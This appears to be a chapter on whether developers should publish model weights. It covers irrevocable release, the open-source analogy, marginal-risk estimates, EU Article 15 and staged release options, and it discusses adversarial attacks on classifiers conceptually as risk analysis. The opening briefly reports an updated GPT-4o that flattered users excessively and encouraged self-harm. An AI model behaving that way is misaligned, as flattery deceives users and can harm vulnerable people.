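A developer can't recall published weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Websites that host models can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real obstacle for casual users, but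 a determined attacker can still get a copy from someone who has already downloaded the file.

The developer of a public model can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Suppose a researcher finds a serious weakness in a public encoder and its developer releases a hardened replacement. A company whose door cameras use the old encoder has to hear about the replacement, retrain its private layers and update every camera. Until it does, attackers have both the old weights and a published description of what is wrong with them.

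Once the weights are published, the developer also can't see what people do with the model. A provider that keeps its weights private can look for accounts that send thousands of nearly identical pictures, but an attacker who runs PGD on a downloaded copy sends no such queries. The platform still receives the finished picture and may be able to catch it another way. An attacker who uses a surrogate is equally invisible, so publication removes this protection only where the attacker would otherwise have needed queries.

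Tse and colleagues emphasise that a developer can publish a private model later but can't make it private again. This is a reason to wait when the risk is uncertain, provided the developer expects to learn something in the meantime. Waiting also means that users go without the model and testers find its flaws later.

### Is it like open-source software?

Programmers often argue that publishing source code makes software safer, because with enough reviewers somebody will notice every bug. Zingg and colleagues give four arguments that this reasoning fails for large language models, even when the developer publishes the weights, the training data and the code.

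1. **Outsiders can't check where the weights came from.** With software, a user can often rebuild the program from its source code and compare the two files bit by bit. Training a large model again is extremely expensive, and random variation means that the new weights would differ anyway.
2. **Nobody can read the weights.** Reviewers can follow what a line of code does, but they can't predict a model's behaviour by looking at its weights, and its training data are too vast to examine thoroughly.
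3. **Flaws are hard to repair.** A software patch usually changes a few lines. Fine-tuning a model to remove a flaw is unreliable and sometimes only hides it, while full retraining costs too much to repeat after every discovery.
4. **The victim is often someone else.** A company installs a software patch to protect itself. Someone who uses a language model to plan an attack on other people has no reason to install a safer version, and can keep the old one.

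Zingg and colleagues conclude from the last two reasons that openness currently favours attackers. Outside testing may reveal a flaw, but the developer can't easily fix it, and attackers can keep using the flawed version.

The first reason applies less to image classifiers. It matters mainly for hidden backdoors, because an attacker can compute a perturbation from the weights wherever they came from. It is also a smaller obstacle for classifiers. Zingg and colleagues say that researchers have verified the training of language models with about a billion weights, and most image classifiers are smaller.

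The second reason does carry over, since a classifier's weights are no easier to read. But testers can learn how the model behaves under attack without reading them, by running PGD or AutoAttack and counting the mistakes. This often proves that a model is unsafe, though a model that passes isn't necessarily safe.

Classifiers are also hard to repair. A developer can't remove an adversarial example the way they would fix an isolated bug, and a newly trained network shares many of the old one's weaknesses. But retraining a small classifier is affordable, which may not be true of a large language model.

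The fourth reason mostly fails. To get a banned picture past a platform's filter, an attacker has to fool the platform's copy, so changing their own copy doesn't help. The platform wants its filter to work and can replace it, after which the old weights are only a surrogate. They may be a good surrogate, but the attacker no longer has the exact gradient and can't test pictures reliably in private. The fourth reason is stronger for products that nobody maintains, such as an old camera that no longer gets updates.

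#### Replies to the argument

One reply to Zingg and colleagues is that they compare open models with open-source software, while a developer has to choose between an open model and a closed one. They acknowledge that users of a closed model can check only its answers, and that the provider can replace the model without telling them. Users who run published weights at least know they are using the same model they tested. This reply addresses the concern about trust well, but it doesn't show that an open model is harder to attack.

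A second reply is that defenders have learned a great deal from open models. Zingg and colleagues accept this, and say that much of what is known about attacks on language models came from research on open weights that also applied to closed ones. Researchers likewise exposed dozens of weak defences for image classifiers by attacking them with full access. Publishing a model may therefore make other models safer, a benefit that is easy to miss when counting only the attacks on that model.

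The comparison may also overstate how much openness reduces flaws in software. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference in the number or severity of flaws between open and closed software. People have other reasons to prefer open software, including lower cost and the freedom to change it, and these can apply to open models too.

Zingg and colleagues say that no simple rule works for deciding whether developers should keep their weights private. They say publishing the weights may suit users who want to run and adapt a model themselves, while a closed model may suit people with little technical knowledge. They also call for research to measure how much risk each part of a release adds.

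### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the additional risk that a release creates, compared with what people could already do using closed models or older technology. Here, that means the extra harm attackers would do if the weights were public. A high attack success rate with the weights isn't enough to show that the marginal risk is high, because the rate without them may be almost as high.

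Suppose attackers make $N$ attempts, each success causes $h$ units of harm, and publishing the weights raises the success rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The added harm is

$$\Delta H = N\,h\,(p_1-p_0).$$

The table uses an invented example with 1,000 attempts and 100 units of harm per success. It shows the effect of publication raising the success rate to 95%, first where attackers have no good alternative and then where they already have excellent public surrogates.

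| Attackers' alternative | Success before release | Success after release | Extra successes | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak surrogates | 30% | 95% | 650 | 65,000 |
| Excellent surrogates | 93% | 95% | 20 | 2,000 |

The published model is equally easy to attack in both cases, but the release does over 30 times as much damage in the first.

The formula assumes that publication doesn't change the number of attempts, but more people may try attacks if they become easier. Suppose the release in the second row doubles the attempts to 2,000. The total harm then rises from 93,000 units to 190,000, so the release adds 97,000 units instead of 2,000. Kapoor and colleagues describe a real case in which open image generators made it much easier for people without expertise to create fake sexual images of specific people, which skilled users of photo-editing software could already do.

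Publication can also reduce harm. If outside testers help the developer lower the success rate to 85%, and attempts stay at 1,000, the release in the second row prevents 80 successes and 8,000 units of harm.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask for more than a comparison of success rates. Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without the open model.
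3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they applied these steps to seven studies of other dangers from open models, such as scams and disinformation, they found that the analysis in six was incomplete. Those six could still have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

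Judging each release by its marginal risk also has a weakness, because small increases add up. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can greatly increase the total risk even if each one seems acceptable. Suppose that, in the invented case, 13 developers publish models one after another, and each release raises attackers' success rate by five percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say that their model added only 5,000 units of harm, but together they have raised the success rate from 30% to 95% and added 65,000 units. The excellent surrogates in the second row of the table presumably came from earlier releases too.

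The method also gives a developer no way to weigh the added harm against the benefits of a release or the drawbacks of not releasing. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### A bird identifier, a content filter and a road-sign reader

The choice is easy for an app that names birds, because hardly anyone gains by making it call a robin a wren, and a mistake does very little harm. Publishing the weights may raise an attacker's success rate from 30% to 95%, but if each success causes 0.01 units of harm, 1,000 attempts would cause only 6.5 more units. Publication would also let birdwatchers and ecologists use the model without a phone signal. The main thing to check is whether the same encoder is also used in a more sensitive system, such as the one the company uses to check customers' identity.

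Many motivated attackers target a platform's content filter, and they can try again when they fail. If the platform built the filter on a public encoder, attackers already have much of what they need, so publishing the remaining layers may add little. Publishing the weights would matter more if the platform trained the filter privately and without a defence. As a rough guide, the best transfer attack on undefended ImageNet models produced an error rate of about 71%, compared with nearly 100% for an attack with the weights. In the invented case, that difference of about 29 points adds 29,000 units of harm. The true figure is probably smaller, because some attackers without the weights would use queries or simple edits instead.

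Publishing the filter would help small websites that can't afford to train their own. It would also let outsiders find out which harmless pictures it blocks. But if hundreds of sites install the same filter, a picture that passes one will usually pass them all, so each successful attack does more harm. The developer should therefore count attacks on everyone likely to use the filter, not only those on its own platform.

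The road-sign reader shows why the threat has to be specific. Attackers seem not to need the weights to create false signs. Ma and colleagues' pictures misled two car brands in 97% of tests without them, so publication could raise that rate by three percentage points at most. Publication could matter more for attacks that hide a real sign, where a single success could kill someone. Without the weights, these attacks succeeded against commercial cars in about 7% of combinations, while the best attack with the weights had an estimated 45% chance against a research detector. If real cars were as vulnerable as that detector, publication would raise the success rate by about 38 percentage points.

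That 45% comes from different detectors, so we can't use it to predict what would happen to a particular car. But the case for publication is weak, because drivers gain little from downloading a sign reader and the manufacturer could let independent laboratories test it without publishing the weights. The manufacturer still has to prepare for a leak, because anyone who buys the car gets a copy of the model.

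### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

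Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy, specifies no attack that a system must withstand, and doesn't require providers to keep their weights private. Providers' measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so a provider that publishes its weights would presumably have to plan for attackers who use them.

These duties would already apply to many systems, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that providers who follow the published standards will be presumed to have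 met their obligations. Those standards may therefore affect robustness testing more in practice than the general wording of Article 15.

Of the three examples, the bird app is almost certainly not high-risk, and an ordinary content filter probably isn't either. A road-sign reader can affect safety, but cars come under separate EU vehicle rules, so Article 15 doesn't apply to it directly. Article 15 is more relevant to systems covered by Annex III, such as those that identify people remotely from their faces.

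The US guidance leaves the choice open. In the 2023 edition of their taxonomy, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in January 2024, Vassilev and colleagues ask whether society should allow open models at all. They compare two earlier decisions. Society accepted that criminals would have access to strong cryptography, but decided that uncontrolled genetic engineering was too dangerous to allow. Vassilev and colleagues don't say which precedent AI should follow, but they say people should decide before models become too powerful.

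Both comparisons fit image classifiers poorly because they concern people who misuse a powerful tool, whereas someone who attacks a classifier wants it to fail.

### Choices between open and closed

A developer can also choose something between full publication and full secrecy. The table compares the main options.

| Choice | Who can test with gradients | Who can run it locally | What attackers gain | Can the developer reverse it? |
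|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid or free online access | Only the developer | Nobody else | Queries | Yes |
| Vetted access | Approved testers | Approved users, if the terms allow it | Nothing, unless a copy leaks | Partly |
| Delayed release | Everyone, after the delay | Everyone, after the delay | The exact gradient of an older model | Only before the release |
| Publishing a different model | Everyone, but not on the deployed model | Everyone | A surrogate | No |
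| Full publication | Everyone | Everyone | The exact gradient | No |

With vetted access, the developer gives the weights to selected auditors or researchers under agreed conditions. This preserves much of the value of outside testing. Zingg and colleagues suggest that auditors could also make unannounced checks that the company is using the model it showed them. But fewer people look for flaws, and the developer may avoid choosing its harshest critics. The weights can also leak. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 1, which the company meant to limit to approved users in 2023, as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce. Giving a few auditors access on the developer's own computers would be safer than giving thousands of researchers their own copies.

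A developer can combine vetted access with a delay by releasing the model to progressively larger groups. Casper and colleagues say that this gives the developer time to notice unexpected uses and change its plans. The delay is useful only if the developer uses it to test the model and is willing to cancel the release. A platform could also publish an old filter after replacing it. Attackers would get a surrogate instead of the deployed weights, but it would be a good one if the new filter used the same encoder and similar training pictures.

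The last option is to publish one model and deploy another. Its safety depends on how different the two are, and on which one the developer publishes. Perturbations computed on the hardened encoder FARE worked well against CLIP, but perturbations computed on CLIP did not work well against FARE, so a company with a similar pair would do better to publish the ordinary encoder and deploy the hardened one. But attackers could harden the public encoder themselves, since the method is public, and might get a much better surrogate.

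This option also loses part of the value of publication. Researchers can study the published model and other companies can use it, but a good test result for that model is weak evidence about the one that makes the decisions. Someone outside the company would still need access to the deployed model's weights to find out how well it resists attack.
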